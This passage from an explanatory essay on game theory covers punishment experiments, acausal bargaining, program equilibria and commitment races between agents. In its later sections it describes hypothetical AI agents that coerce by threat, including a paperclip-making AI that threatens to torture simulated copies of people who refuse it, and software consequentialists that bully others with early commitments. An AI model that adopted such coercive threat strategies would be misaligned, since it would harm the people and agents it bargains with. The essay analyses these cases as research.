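Some people also delayed their punishments until the last round, when nobody could retaliate. Nikiforakis and Engelmann (2011), in *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds*, prevented this by opening a new round of punishment whenever someone had punished in the previous one. Participants saw the danger of feuds and mostly avoided them, partly by leaving free riders alone. Only about 7 per cent of groups had enough rounds of punishment for a vendetta to be possible, according to Fehl, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2012), in *I Dare You to Punish Me*. When a feud could continue from one period to the next, participants punished much less, and contributions and earnings gradually fell behind those of groups in which nobody could take revenge. The effect on earnings may not be robust, since an earlier version of the study, *Feuds in the Laboratory?* (2008), found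 no significant difference in total earnings.

In a longer experiment, people still cooperated when retaliation was possible, but they gained little from cooperating. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) reports on 120 students in Melbourne who played for 30 periods in fixed groups. Average contributions were 5.2 tokens without punishment, 13.5 with punishment that nobody could avenge, and 12.6 with unlimited retaliation. In the second half of the experiment, average earnings per person per period were 22.7 tokens without punishment, 27.7 with punishment that nobody could avenge, and 24.3 with retaliation. Earnings with retaliation were not significantly higher than earnings without punishment. Some groups kept feuding, and spending on punishment did not decline over time.

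Fehl and colleagues observed far more feuds. They put 96 students in groups of four and gave them five rounds of punishment in each of three periods. They counted a vendetta whenever A punished B, B retaliated and A punished again. They recorded 71 vendettas, almost half of which ended only because the rounds ran out. People who took part in vendettas earned about 10 euros on average, compared with 17 for those who never did. The share of participants who contributed still rose from 48 per cent in the first period to 72 per cent in the third.

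A likely reason for the difference is the size of the possible reprisals. Fehl and colleagues note that people in Nikiforakis and Engelmann's experiment could spend all their remaining money on a single act of punishment, so starting a fight was very risky. In their own experiment, one act of punishment could take at most 3 euros from an opponent. The threat of ruinous retaliation seems to have prevented fights that people were willing to start when the stakes were low. The pie model has the same trade-off, since a higher retaliation rate makes greed less attractive but clashes more destructive.

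People were less likely to retaliate against a punishment they had earned. When a contributor punished a non-contributor, a vendetta followed in 23 per cent of cases. Vendettas followed about half of all other first punishments, including those in which a non-contributor punished a contributor. Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012), in *Normative conflict and feuds*, deliberately created disagreement by making the common pot worth more to some members than to others, which left more than one plausible rule about who should contribute what. Punishment was then much more likely to start a feud. In both experiments everyone could see what the others had contributed, so the disagreement was about what they should have contributed.

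Fehl and colleagues also tested pairs, which are closer to the baron and the countess than groups of four are. The 42 students who played in pairs had only 12 vendettas in five periods, but they cooperated about 80 per cent of the time, so there was little to punish.

Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, tested whether teams would behave more sensibly than individuals. At York, 336 students played either alone or in teams of three that discussed each decision by text chat. Allowing punishment and retaliation raised contributions modestly for individuals and teams, but neither increase was statistically significant. People who had punished low contributors faced retaliation about as severe as those who had punished generous ones. When the researchers coded the chat logs, the only motive that reliably predicted retaliation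 was emotion, such as anger at having been punished.

### Offenders who can outlast a commitment

The repeated-game scheme assumes that punishers will punish because it is in their interest. An authority without that interest may try to commit itself to punishing instead. Larcom and Sarr (2018), in *On the Perils of Commitment to Punishment when Criminals Are Strategic*, argue that this can backfire if the commitment is strong but breakable. They model offenders whom the authorities can identify but cannot yet catch. Because these offenders can still do harm, they have something to bargain with.

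An earlier paper, *What shall we do with the bad dictator?* (Larcom, Sarr and Willems, 2014), applies the idea to the International Criminal Court. By setting up the court, governments made it more harmful to themselves to break a promise to prosecute dictators. They will still grant a dictator an amnesty if his staying in power would harm them more than breaking the promise. Suppose that breaking it does them 10 units of harm. A dictator who can do them 12 units of harm by staying gets his amnesty. If they raise the harm from breaking the promise to 20, that dictator must either behave better or do more than 20 units of harm. Dictators who are unwilling to go that far are deterred and the rest do more harm, so Larcom, Sarr and Willems expect a stronger commitment to lead to fewer but more gruesome crimes.

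A perfect commitment would not have this problem, because no amount of harm could secure an amnesty. Both sides in the pie example had perfect commitments. If one side would instead abandon its commitment once its losses passed 30 units, and the other side could work that out, the other side would have a reason to adopt a policy of inflicting 31. A policy of retaliation that looks excessive may therefore be a calculated attempt to make the punisher give up.

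### What a single acausal encounter lacks

If two agents deal with each other only once and never observe each other, there is no next round, so the discount factor is effectively zero and every offence in the worked example benefits the offender. Grabbing gains 2, resisting gains 1, and failing to punish gains 1. An agent that can commit to a policy does not need a later reward to punish, so commitment can replace that part of the scheme. But the punisher's commitment alone gives the punished agent no reason to submit. The punished agent benefits from submitting only if the punisher's policy treats agents that submit better than agents that resist, and if the punished agent has worked this out in advance.

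Agents in an acausal bargain also have no shared record of who offended first. Players in a repeated game can look back at earlier moves, but these agents have only their models of each other's policies, and neither policy need come before the other. Each agent may classify the other's policy as the offence and its own as the punishment. A rule of restarting the punishment whenever the other agent resists would then give them no point at which to stop, even if both had adopted it.

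The experiments provide little evidence about how often or how harshly agents in an acausal bargain would retaliate. The participants were mostly students in European and Australian laboratories, and Otto points out in *The cultural foundations of cooperation enforcement* that societies differ greatly in how they enforce cooperation. The participants also reacted to punishments they had received, often in anger, while agents in an acausal bargain would have to settle their responses beforehand. The experiments do support the general mechanism that retaliation can use up the gains from cooperation and that the fear of it can protect free riders. Agents that choose their policies in advance could face both problems even without anger.

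## Whose commitment comes first when agents only model each other?

Agents that only model each other have no record of who offended first, but threats between them still depend on one commitment coming before another. For instance, the countess pays the baron only because she treats his policy as fixed. If she had committed to refusing before she thought about him, and he had worked that out, he would not have threatened her.

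### First in reasoning

Readers of *The Blackmail Equation* disagreed about whether "first" means anything here. One held that whoever commits first wins, since a vow never to pay is useless to the countess once she expects the baron to carry out his threat anyway. Another replied that an agent's source code already determines everything it will do, so there is no moment at which it becomes committed. A third partly reconciled these views by arguing that clock time matters only when it affects who learns what, and that a commitment wins if the other agent learns of it while still undecided.

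An agent moves second if it works out the other's commitment before fixing its own. Suppose the countess decides on Monday and the baron on Tuesday. If on Monday she predicts his decision and adapts to it, his commitment comes first, although he makes it a day later. One agent can also move second to another in a separate universe, even though they share no clock. If both agents fix their commitments before modelling each other, neither moves second.

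Armstrong argues that two agents can't both be first, because the baron's method works only if the countess treats his tactic as fixed. If she had the same advantage over him, she would instead work out how he would respond to each of her own tactics, and his assumption about her would be false. Each may believe that the other will adapt, but they can't both be right. Armstrong originally argued that two such agents would loop forever, but he replaced that argument because it applied only to certain naive algorithms.

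He also wrote the two agents as programs, which shows where the order comes from. The baron's program tests each tactic by running the countess's program with that tactic supplied as a fact. Her program runs his only if it hasn't been given such a fact, so the regress stops. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that nothing obliges the countess to be that program, since she could simply not pay, whatever the baron does.

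### When both act as if they were first

Philosophers had already discussed what happens when both sides reason like the baron. Edward McClennen considered a rule under which a player judges each strategy by what would happen if the opponent foresaw it and made the best response. In *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (Gibbard, 1992), Allan Gibbard agreed with him that the rule is bad. When two drivers in a game of Chicken follow it, each concludes that if he drives straight on, the other will have foreseen it and will swerve, so both drive straight on and crash.

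McClennen blamed the standard assumption that rational players can predict each other. Gibbard thought the assumption was harmless and that the rule rested on confusing two claims. A driver may reasonably believe the first, "if I am going to drive straight on, he expects me to", if both drivers are rational and know it. The second, "if I were to drive straight on, he would expect me to", doesn't follow, because if swerving is the rational choice, the opponent expects a swerve and driving on would surprise him.

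Gibbard compared this to someone who is reliably good at arithmetic and has won prizes of $58 and $67, but can collect the money only by stating the correct total. This person can truthfully say "if I am going to answer $130, then the total is $130". But answering $130 for that reason would be foolish, because the total is $125 whatever they answer.

It is less clear which claim applies in acausal bargaining. A nearly perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem would have foreseen either choice, so the second claim seems true there, and functional decision theory relies on something like it. *A cat-belling problem for FDT* (jessicata, 2026) argues that this kind of claim has no well-defined meaning, because an algorithm's output is a mathematical fact and there is no agreed way to say what else would be true if the output were different. Yudkowsky and Soares described this as perhaps the largest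 open problem for their theory. If it has no solution, there may be no fact about whether the countess would have modelled the baron differently had he committed differently, and so no fact about whose commitment came first.

Reading the other agent's source code doesn't guarantee a prediction either. Gibbard imagined two robots playing ampeh, a Ghanaian game in which one player tries to jump on the same foot as the other, who tries to avoid a match. Each robot can read the other's program, and neither can randomise. If both could predict each other in time, one would always match and the other would always avoid a match, which is impossible, so at least one must fail to predict the other.

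Committing first can be a disadvantage. An agent that cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma because it assumes the other agent reasons as it does has in effect committed first, and a better predictor can exploit it. A reader raised this worry about *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025), a research note on language models. The reader thought Chan had shown that some models were inclined to cooperate for this reason, but that successful cooperation between different models would require further abilities. The reader also said there was some evidence that GPT-5, the note's main example, could be exploited.

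### Programs that simulate each other

Suppose a crime boss knows a new mayor's secrets. Each lets a program decide what to do, and each program can read the other. The boss most wants to be paid, but would rather leave the mayor alone than make a threat and be refused. The mayor would rather pay than see the secrets published. Each program can be either a "rock", whose action doesn't depend on what the other does or would do, or a conditioner, which runs the other program and then chooses the best response.

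| | Mayor is a rock that never pays | Mayor is a conditioner |
|---|---|---|
| Boss is a rock that always blackmails | Blackmail and refusal: both lose | Blackmail and payment |
| Boss is a conditioner | No blackmail | Neither program ever finishes |

A rock, which keeps its policy whatever the other side does, gets its way against a conditioner, which predicts the other side's policy and responds to it. This holds whether the rock is the blackmailer or the victim, because "always blackmail" and "never pay" are the same kind of commitment. If both are rocks, the blackmailer makes the threat and the victim refuses to pay. If both are conditioners, the boss's program runs the mayor's, which runs the boss's, and so on without end, so neither produces a decision.

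The oldest way around this avoids simulation. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a program can cooperate if the other program is an exact copy of it and defect otherwise. Two copies then cooperate, and neither player could do better by submitting a different program. But the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld points out in the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026) that an extra space in one program would make both defect.

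In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Oesterheld proposes a program that simulates its opponent but makes sure the simulation stops. It cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the result. If that probability is 5 per cent, two such programs go through a chain of simulations about 20 levels deep on average. The last program in the chain cooperates without simulating anything, and each program above it copies the one below, so both players cooperate every time. Against an opponent that always defects, the program cooperates only about once in 20 games.

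In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) designed programs that cooperate based on proofs about each other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that Oesterheld's program can also cooperate with proof-based programs. The LessWrong post *acausal normalcy* favours arguments and proofs over simulations because they need less computation and don't lead to an infinite regress. But in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about an opponent such as a large neural network, whereas a simulator can run it.

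### What stopping the regress leaves open

The same repair works less well for the boss and the mayor. Let each program stop with probability e at every level and take the default action that suits it, which is to blackmail for the boss and to refuse for the mayor. Otherwise it simulates the other and responds as before. Let b be the probability that the boss blackmails and m the probability that the mayor is willing to pay. Then:

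- b = e + (1 - e)m, because the boss blackmails by default or on finding a mayor who would pay;
- m = (1 - e)b, because the mayor pays only on finding a boss who would blackmail.

These give b = 1/(2 - e). When e is 5 per cent, the boss blackmails about 51 per cent of the time, and the mayor refuses about as often. Each program's random stops are independent of the other's, so the two clash in about 26 per cent of cases.

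Both programs now finish, but their defaults decide the outcome. If the boss's default were to leave the mayor alone, there would be no blackmail. If the mayor's default were to pay and the boss's were to blackmail, the boss would collect every time. Each side therefore has a reason to commit to a stubborn default, which brings back the original contest. Proof-based programs have a default too, which is to defect whenever they fail to find a proof that they should cooperate. In *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search* (November 2026), transhumanist_atom_understander objects to this rule and tries to design a program that doesn't need it.

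Cooper and colleagues describe programs like Oesterheld's as playing an imagined repeated game, with each level of simulation as one round. Like a real repeated game, it can support many different divisions and doesn't select one. With three or more players, Oesterheld's original program may also never finish running, because if each program simulates two others, the number of simulations nearly doubles at every level.

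In one of their examples, players 2 and 3 can each either give everyone 3 units or keep 8 for themselves, and player 1 can punish one of them by moving 3 units from that player to the other. To keep the simulations from multiplying, player 1 might simulate only one of the other players, chosen at random. If player 1 then sees player 2 defect, it can't tell whether player 2 is the offender or is punishing player 3 for a defection in a deeper simulation, so it doesn't know whom to punish.

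Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses it to work out which imagined round it is in, then simulates everyone in the earlier rounds to determine who defected first. The shared sequence lets programs sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the least the others can force on them. Programs can sustain only some of these payoffs without it, and nobody has yet worked out exactly which. Agents that have never been in contact may not share such a sequence.

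### The Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma

Yudkowsky has argued that an agent facing threats should be willing to behave like a rock, because a rock does so well against a conditioner. His example adds a third option to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a nuke that lowers both players' payoffs by 100 if either uses it.

| Payoffs (A, B) | B cooperates | B defects | B nukes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | (3, 3) | (0, 5) | (-100, -100) |
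| A defects | (5, 0) | (1, 1) | (-100, -100) |
| A nukes | (-100, -100) | (-100, -100) | (-100, -100) |

A can threaten to nuke unless B cooperates, while planning to defect if B cooperates. B then gets 0 by yielding and -100 by refusing. But A would have no reason to threaten a rock that always defects, because the threat wouldn't change what the rock does and A would do better to defect too. The threat is worth making only to an agent that would yield to it. Acting like a rock is very easy, so in Yudkowsky's view a rational agent should do at least as well as one and should not be built to respond to threats. It should still respond to offers, because two programs that can read each other both gain by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

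Yudkowsky allowed for one exception, an opponent that wants to punish particular ways of making decisions and will accept losses to do so. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (May 2025) suggests an ordinary motive for doing this. A threatener with many victims might occasionally nuke a "rock", an agent whose policy doesn't depend on anyone else's, to convince the other victims that becoming rocks won't help them. The threatener has then become a kind of rock too, since its own policy no longer depends on anyone else's. The post raises the question of whether an agent with Yudkowsky's policy would then get both sides nuked or give way.

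The threatener's policy benefits it only if refusals are rare. Let q be the share of targets who refuse. The threatener gets 5(1 - q) - 100q on average, compared with 1 from mutual defection, so q must be below 4/105, or about 3.8 per cent. Nuking a target who refuses leaves the threatener 101 units worse off than mutual defection, while a target who yields leaves it only 4 units better off, so more than 25 targets must yield for each one who refuses. If the threatener could have had mutual cooperation instead, refusals would have to stay below about 1.9 per cent.

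A single target that refuses gains 1 unit if the threat is a bluff and loses 100 if it is real. If it takes the threatener's policy as given, it should therefore yield unless it is about 99 per cent sure of a bluff. One refusal in every 26 encounters would make the threat unprofitable, but a target that refuses alone suffers the full loss and hardly changes the refusal rate. Refusing makes more sense if many targets reason in the same way, because they will then all refuse or all yield. Even then, refusing protects them only if the threatener works out the refusal rate before committing, because one that has already committed will nuke them all.

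### Commitments about commitments

The threatener in the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma punishes others for their policy of refusing to be threatened. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, study commitments of this kind, which are irrevocable and can depend on others' commitments. Their main example is based on the letters in which each new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Suppose spies report that an enemy has ordered its own submarines to attack if the letter calls for retaliation. Ordering retaliation would then bring on the attack it was meant to deter, while ruling it out would leave Britain open to attack.

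If Britain could have committed first, it might have announced that it would order no retaliation if its enemies did the same, and would otherwise attack them at once. Its enemies, rather than Britain, would then have had to adapt.

In a two-player game, a leader can force an outcome on a follower if the leader can otherwise bring about something worse for the follower. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the worst outcome the leader can usefully threaten is mutual defection, which gives the follower 1. A leader that can't randomise therefore does best by committing to cooperate if and only if the follower does, and both get 3 whoever leads. If a nuke is added to the game, the leader can get 5 and leave the follower with 0, so both players badly want to lead.

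Landis and Schwartzbach call a game resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when players can make such commitments, in any order. They compare two schemes for holding a buyer's payment until the goods arrive. One is resilient, but in the other a seller who commits first can force the buyer to dispute the delivery of an item that did arrive, and so to lose a deposit. Two-player games can be tested for resilience efficiently if players can see all earlier moves, but the problem is computationally hard in general.

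This analysis takes as given the order in which agents commit. Landis and Schwartzbach have in mind programs on a public blockchain, where the order in which people deploy them can provide that order. Agents that only model each other have no such order, and each could commit to punishing the other for the commitment that the other is about to make.

### Committing before looking

If learning another agent's commitment too early puts an agent in the weaker position, it could decide not to look. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposes that an agent choose a fair demand, bind itself to that demand, and only then model anyone else. In the post's example, a future society simulates alternative histories and finds one containing an AI that wants only to make paperclips. The AI threatens to torture copies of anyone who simulates it and doesn't make paperclips. The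 society gives in because it looked before committing to anything. If it had first bound itself to resist all threats and to return half of any harm, the AI would have gained nothing by threatening it.

On this account, agents can keep thinking until they simulate the others, or until their decision has taken so much computation that the others can no longer simulate them. The author's first doubt was whether an agent could think carefully about its commitment without accidentally imagining the others in enough detail for their threats to work. That seems a fair worry, since choosing a demand that others will accept involves thinking about them. Even with this doubt, the author put the chance of success at 75 per cent.

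Three days later the author described a more serious flaw. Suppose an agent that refuses all ultimatums makes an exception for any rock that made its ultimatum without foreseeing the exception. In the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, this raises the agent's payoff against such a rock from -100 to 0. It doesn't encourage anyone to become a rock, because the exception excludes anyone who does so to exploit it. Every careful agent would seem to have a reason to add it. But then becoming a rock is a winning strategy, as long as the rock doesn't know that it is. A reader of *The Blackmail Equation* had suggested almost the same exception for the countess. She would give in only to blackmailers who would have threatened her anyway, and who had not made themselves that way because she would give in.

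The reader who had argued that refusing an unfair offer punishes the earlier decision to be unfair replied that if yielding to innocent-looking rocks became common, unfair agents would turn themselves into rocks and hide where the rocks came from. Others would then become suspicious of all rocks and refuse them, so the disguise would stop working.

How well this reply works depends on how much the agent loses by refusing. Suppose an agent can't tell innocent rocks from disguised ones, and that a policy of refusing both would lead every would-be disguised rock to bargain fairly. An ultimatum offers the agent 20 units out of 100. Refusal leaves both sides with nothing, while a fair deal would give each 50. The agent then loses 20 units each time it refuses an innocent rock and gains 30 for each disguised rock it deters. The policy is worthwhile if there would otherwise be more than two disguised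 rocks for every three innocent ones. In the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent loses 100 by refusing an innocent rock and gains at most 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation, by deterring a disguised one. Refusal is then worthwhile only if disguised rocks would otherwise outnumber innocent ones by more than 33 to one.

The reply also works only if would-be rocks foresee the refusal, although they may be much simpler than the agents refusing them. The post's author at first thought this impossible, then conceded that a complex agent's decisions might be built from simpler algorithms that a simpler mind could imagine. The author came to think the reader's account might be better than the original proposal, but was less confident than before that commitment races end fairly.

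## Would rational agents foresee the clash and avoid it?

If two agents commit to incompatible demands, each gets less than it could have had by giving way. Agents that reason well can foresee this, so it seems natural to expect them to reach an agreement instead.

Political scientists face the same puzzle about war. Powell notes in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that fighting is costly, so it is hard to see why bargaining ever breaks down when some settlement would have left both sides better off. Economists face a similar puzzle about strikes. Powell lists two main explanations, private information and commitment problems. Political scientists usually use "commitment problem" to mean that the sides can't bind themselves to keep a deal. Agents in an acausal bargain may have the opposite problem, because they can bind themselves very firmly and may do so too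 soon.

### The race to commit

*The Commitment Races problem* explains why agents might bind themselves too soon. Kokotajlo's argument concerns consequentialists in a narrow sense, meaning agents that look only at the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how their options came about. If someone maliciously makes refusal harmful, such an agent considers only the harm. Kokotajlo calls these agents both bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves.

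Reputation usually limits both habits. Even a consequentialist child won't hand over lunch money if doing so will lead to much more bullying. But when the stakes are high enough, or reputation matters little enough, the agent that commits first can largely control what the others do, so each agent has a reason to commit quickly.

But an agent also needs time to work out which commitments are sensible. Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to grab the larger part of a pot and end the game or let the pot grow. Both do well if they let it grow for a long time, but each would rather grab it just before the other does. In a commitment race, knowledge takes the place of the pot. All the agents would benefit from learning more before they commit, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the rest.

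Acausal bargaining adds to the pressure to commit early. Other agents may be working out an agent's thoughts and acting on them, so it can't bluff, and if it keeps thinking, it may discover someone else's commitment. Becoming updateless is tempting for the same reason, since it is like making many commitments at once. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and was later glad that the resolution hadn't really been binding.

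One of three objections Kokotajlo considers is that the agents would surely see the bad outcome coming and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes them to commit earlier than they otherwise would, so when they commit they may be less wise than a person who reads about the problem at leisure.

Another objection is that threats and destructive fights are rare among people today. Kokotajlo answers that software can bind itself just by changing its code, whereas people can rarely make a lifelong commitment at will. For example, a friend of his used to threaten, as a toddler, to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but fortunately she couldn't commit to it. Some artificial agents may also be harder to retaliate against than people, or care less about their reputations. And people do sometimes fight destructively, especially where there is no government.

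The last objection is that an agent gullible enough to accept "commit now, before the others do" would accept many other silly arguments for haste, and so would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes so but wouldn't count on it. The objection also assumes that the argument is silly. If most other agents will adapt to whatever commitments they find, an agent benefits from committing early, so even a very competent agent could accept the argument.

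### When each side's fair demand is the other's bullying

The race can do harm even if nobody is greedy. Kokotajlo describes two systems that both punish bullying but clash because they use different formulas for a fair division. The clash is easiest to see when the agents' payoffs don't add up to a fixed total.

Suppose agent 1 can get any payoff u1 from 0 to 100, and the most agent 2 can then get is u2 = 100 - u1/2. For each unit agent 1 gains, agent 2 loses only half a unit. If they don't agree, both get 0, which is the disagreement point.

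The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains, which here is u1(100 - u1/2). This product rises until u1 reaches 100, so the solution is (100, 50).

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both agents the same fraction of their maximum gain. That maximum is 100 for each agent here, so u1 must equal u2. Solving u = 100 - u/2 gives each agent about 66.7.

Both formulas are based on principles, three of which they share. The chosen agreement should leave no way to make one agent better off without making another worse off, agents in identical positions should get the same payoff, and the units used to measure an agent's payoff should not affect the choice. Nash's fourth principle is that removing agreements that would not have been chosen should not change the choice. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced it with the principle that an agent should not lose when its opportunities improve.

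Suppose that agent 1 could get as much as 200 along the same line. Both formulas would then give (100, 50). Now rule out every agreement that gives agent 1 more than 100. The Nash solution stays at (100, 50), since those agreements would not have been chosen anyway. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to (66.7, 66.7), because the most agent 1 could get has halved while agent 2's maximum has not changed. Careful people can disagree about which result is fairer, and it isn't obvious that greater intelligence would resolve the disagreement.

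| | Agent 2 demands 50 (Nash) | Agent 2 demands 66.7 (Kalai-Smorodinsky) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 demands 100 (Nash) | Agreement at (100, 50) | Clash |
| Agent 1 demands 66.7 (Kalai-Smorodinsky) | Both satisfied, with something left over | Agreement at (66.7, 66.7) |

If each agent picked a formula by tossing a coin, they would clash a quarter of the time. If each picked the one that favoured it, they would always clash. Agent 1 would see agent 2's demand for 66.7 as bullying because the Nash solution gives agent 2 only 50, and agent 2 would see agent 1's demand for 100 as bullying because its own formula gives agent 1 only 66.7. Agent 1 could give way and get 66.7, or agent 2 could give way and get 50. If both refused, they would get nothing, and if they also punished each other, both would end up with negative payoffs.

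A better theory of bargaining may not pick out one formula, because different strategic models support different divisions. Nash supported his solution with a game in which both sides name their demands at once, with some uncertainty about what is available. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* builds a model on how harmful it is to concede. As that harm becomes very large, the model predicts another division, the Kalai solution, which divides the gains in a fixed proportion. With equal proportions, each side gets 66.7 in this example. Two agents could therefore each have a respectable strategic argument for a division that the other regards as bullying.

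### Reasonable beforehand, ruinous afterwards

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, an essay about conflict between AI systems, DiGiovanni (2023) says the optimistic argument also confuses how a policy turned out with whether it was reasonable to choose. A fight is bad for both sides ex post, since some agreement would have been better for each. But their policies may still have been reasonable ex ante, because an agent that is unsure about its opponent may have good reason to accept a small risk of a fight for a good chance of a better deal.

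The baron and the countess can both be in this position. Suppose she believes that some stubborn barons carry out their threats whatever her policy, while the rest threaten only a countess who would pay. If she commits to refusing, only the stubborn barons harm her, but if she is willing to pay, both kinds threaten her and she always loses 10. Her critical probabilities now apply to the share of stubborn barons, so committing to refuse is better if that share is below 10 per cent, or below 8.3 per cent if she also retaliates. The baron's limits on the share of countesses who refuse are still 9.1 and 6.3 per cent.

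Now suppose each puts the share of stubborn opponents at 5 per cent.

| | Average payoff expected from committing | Payoff from not committing | Payoff if both commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron, no retaliation | 4.5 | 0 | -100 |
| Countess, no retaliation | -5 | -10 | -100 |
| Baron, facing retaliation | 2 | 0 | -150 |
| Countess, retaliating | -6 | -10 | -120 |

Both therefore commit, and both get -100 or worse. Each considered the possibility of a clash and judged it unlikely enough to risk, and neither made an error in calculation.

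An optimist could fairly reply that the countess and the baron had wrong beliefs. If all countesses reasoned as she did, all of them would refuse, and the baron should have expected that. Agents that understood each other's reasoning would not both have settled on 5 per cent. But accurate beliefs don't always prevent clashes, even though they make them rarer. Suppose two agents divide 100 units, and each either commits to demanding 70 or stays flexible. Two flexible agents take 50 each, a flexible agent accepts 30 from a committed one, and two committed agents get nothing. If 40 per cent of agents commit, both policies earn 42 units on average, so no agent has a reason to switch even if it knows the true percentage. Yet 16 per cent of encounters leave both sides with nothing, and agents average 8 units less than if they had all stayed flexible.

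DiGiovanni doesn't think catastrophic conflict is likely. He expects fair demands to be more common than aggressive ones, since a wider range of agents will accept them. But he thinks optimists are overconfident, because some agents may have values or starting beliefs that make an aggressive demand worth the risk.

### Would capable agents converge?

DiGiovanni attributes to Yudkowsky the optimistic argument that capable agents can escape mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so they can probably also solve the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes a division and both get nothing if the other rejects it. DiGiovanni thinks these problems are different in kind. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players want to move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation and need only a reliable way to do it. In a bargain, they want different agreements, and better technology for making commitments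 doesn't determine which one they should choose.

A popular answer is that each agent should commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. DiGiovanni calls this the Fair Policy. He argues that even if everyone who uses it has the same idea of fairness, it solves the whole problem only if nearly all agents adopt it or the rest choose their policies in response to it.

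He doubts that nearly all agents would adopt it. They may have to bargain over high stakes before they become extremely capable, especially if they are racing to commit. Even agents that accept the same decision theory may model the problem differently or rely on different evidence about others. Capable agents can be expected to find the most effective method for many problems, but the best bargaining method depends on whom an agent meets. An agent that has mostly met pushovers will have learned something different from one that has mostly met agents that never yield.

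He also doubts that the remaining agents would respond as hoped. An agent that uses the Fair Policy refuses to adjust it to the other side's demands because it doesn't want to be exploited, and the other side may refuse to adjust for the same reason. DiGiovanni cites Udell, who argued that a simple bot could beat a sophisticated reasoner in a commitment race only by accident, by binding itself before it understood why that was valuable. That may be true, but an accidental commitment would still be as binding as a planned one.

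In the comments, a reader pointed out that an agent might be able to simulate its opponent, or might have evidence that most agents reject anything far from an even split. Either would be a good reason to make a modest demand. DiGiovanni replied that an agent committed to a high demand can use the same reasoning to expect others to notice its commitment and ask for less. He also argued that experience wouldn't necessarily teach agents to be fair in such cases. Agents do well when others observe their policies and respond favourably, but a fair policy brings no such benefit when the other side commits before observing anything.

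The reader's evidence would still lower the odds of a clash. If fair agents are common and everyone knows it, an aggressive demand usually fails, so few agents will find it worth making. The convergence argument is a much more persuasive reason to expect few clashes than to expect none.

### Does updatelessness remove the problem?

An updateless agent seems to have no need to race to commit first. It can think for as long as it likes and then do what a wiser version of its earlier self would have committed to. It can also safely learn about other agents' commitments, because it can still respond to a threat in the way that looked best beforehand. If every agent worked like this, none would gain by committing in a hurry.

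DiGiovanni accepts part of this argument. If agent 1 punishes every demand above the Nash solution only because it has never heard of any other fair division, then an open-minded form of updatelessness would fix the mistake. The agent could learn about the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution later and ask what it would have committed to had it known. But this requires two things that he regards as big assumptions, that the agent can reason this way when the stakes are high and that others believe it will.

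But updatelessness doesn't help if both agents know about both solutions and each prefers a different one. Each ignores the other's demand because taking it into account would weaken its own position. DiGiovanni observes that this puts them back in a game of Chicken, where both choose at the same time, each based on its starting beliefs about how likely the other is to swerve.

In the example with demands of 70, suppose both agents initially believe that 30 per cent of agents commit. Committing is then worth 49 on average and staying flexible is worth 44, so two updateless agents both demand 70 and get nothing. They keep to that demand even if each later learns that the other has committed. An agent that responded to this news would have accepted 30.

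The choice between these two kinds of agent is a trade-off. An agent that lets information about its opponent affect its decision can avoid a clash, but the opponent may exploit this by making sure that the information is unwelcome. The agent can't escape the trade-off by learning everything and then deciding what to ignore, because that decision would depend on what it had learned. It has to decide beforehand which kinds of information may influence it, and the best choice depends on what it already believes about others.

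An agent probably risks little by learning about a new fairness formula or a flaw in its own reasoning, and much more by letting its demand depend on what the other side has committed to. If most agents made roughly this distinction, they would avoid the clashes caused by haste or ignorance, but they could still clash over who gets the larger share.

### Economic models of incompatible commitments

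Economists have studied a more tangible version of the problem, in which negotiators commit in public and may later be able to back down. In Crawford (1982), *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, backing down carries a penalty, and each negotiator knows only the size of its own. Dutta (2011), *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, reports that negotiators in Crawford's model may fail to agree. If large penalties are unlikely, every equilibrium (a pair of policies that neither side would gain by changing alone) includes some risk of disagreement. This is because a tough demand will usually succeed if most opponents can back down with little penalty, which tempts both sides to make one.

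*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports that models predict efficient agreements when each side knows how much the other would lose by backing down and chance plays no part. In these models, commitments typically affect only who gets what. But agents that model each other imperfectly may not know how firmly the other is bound, so Crawford's source of disagreement applies to them too. His remedy may not work for them, because his negotiators learn that their demands conflict while they can still withdraw them, and agents that commit before modelling each other have no such chance.

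*Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, however, describes a 2008 model by Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen in which negotiators may be unable to avoid aggressive, incompatible commitments if they can attempt them only before the talks and the attempts sometimes fail. An example shows why. Two negotiators divide 100 units and would get 50 each if neither committed. Either can try to commit at a very small cost, and each attempt succeeds with probability q. A negotiator whose attempt fails accepts whatever the other leaves.

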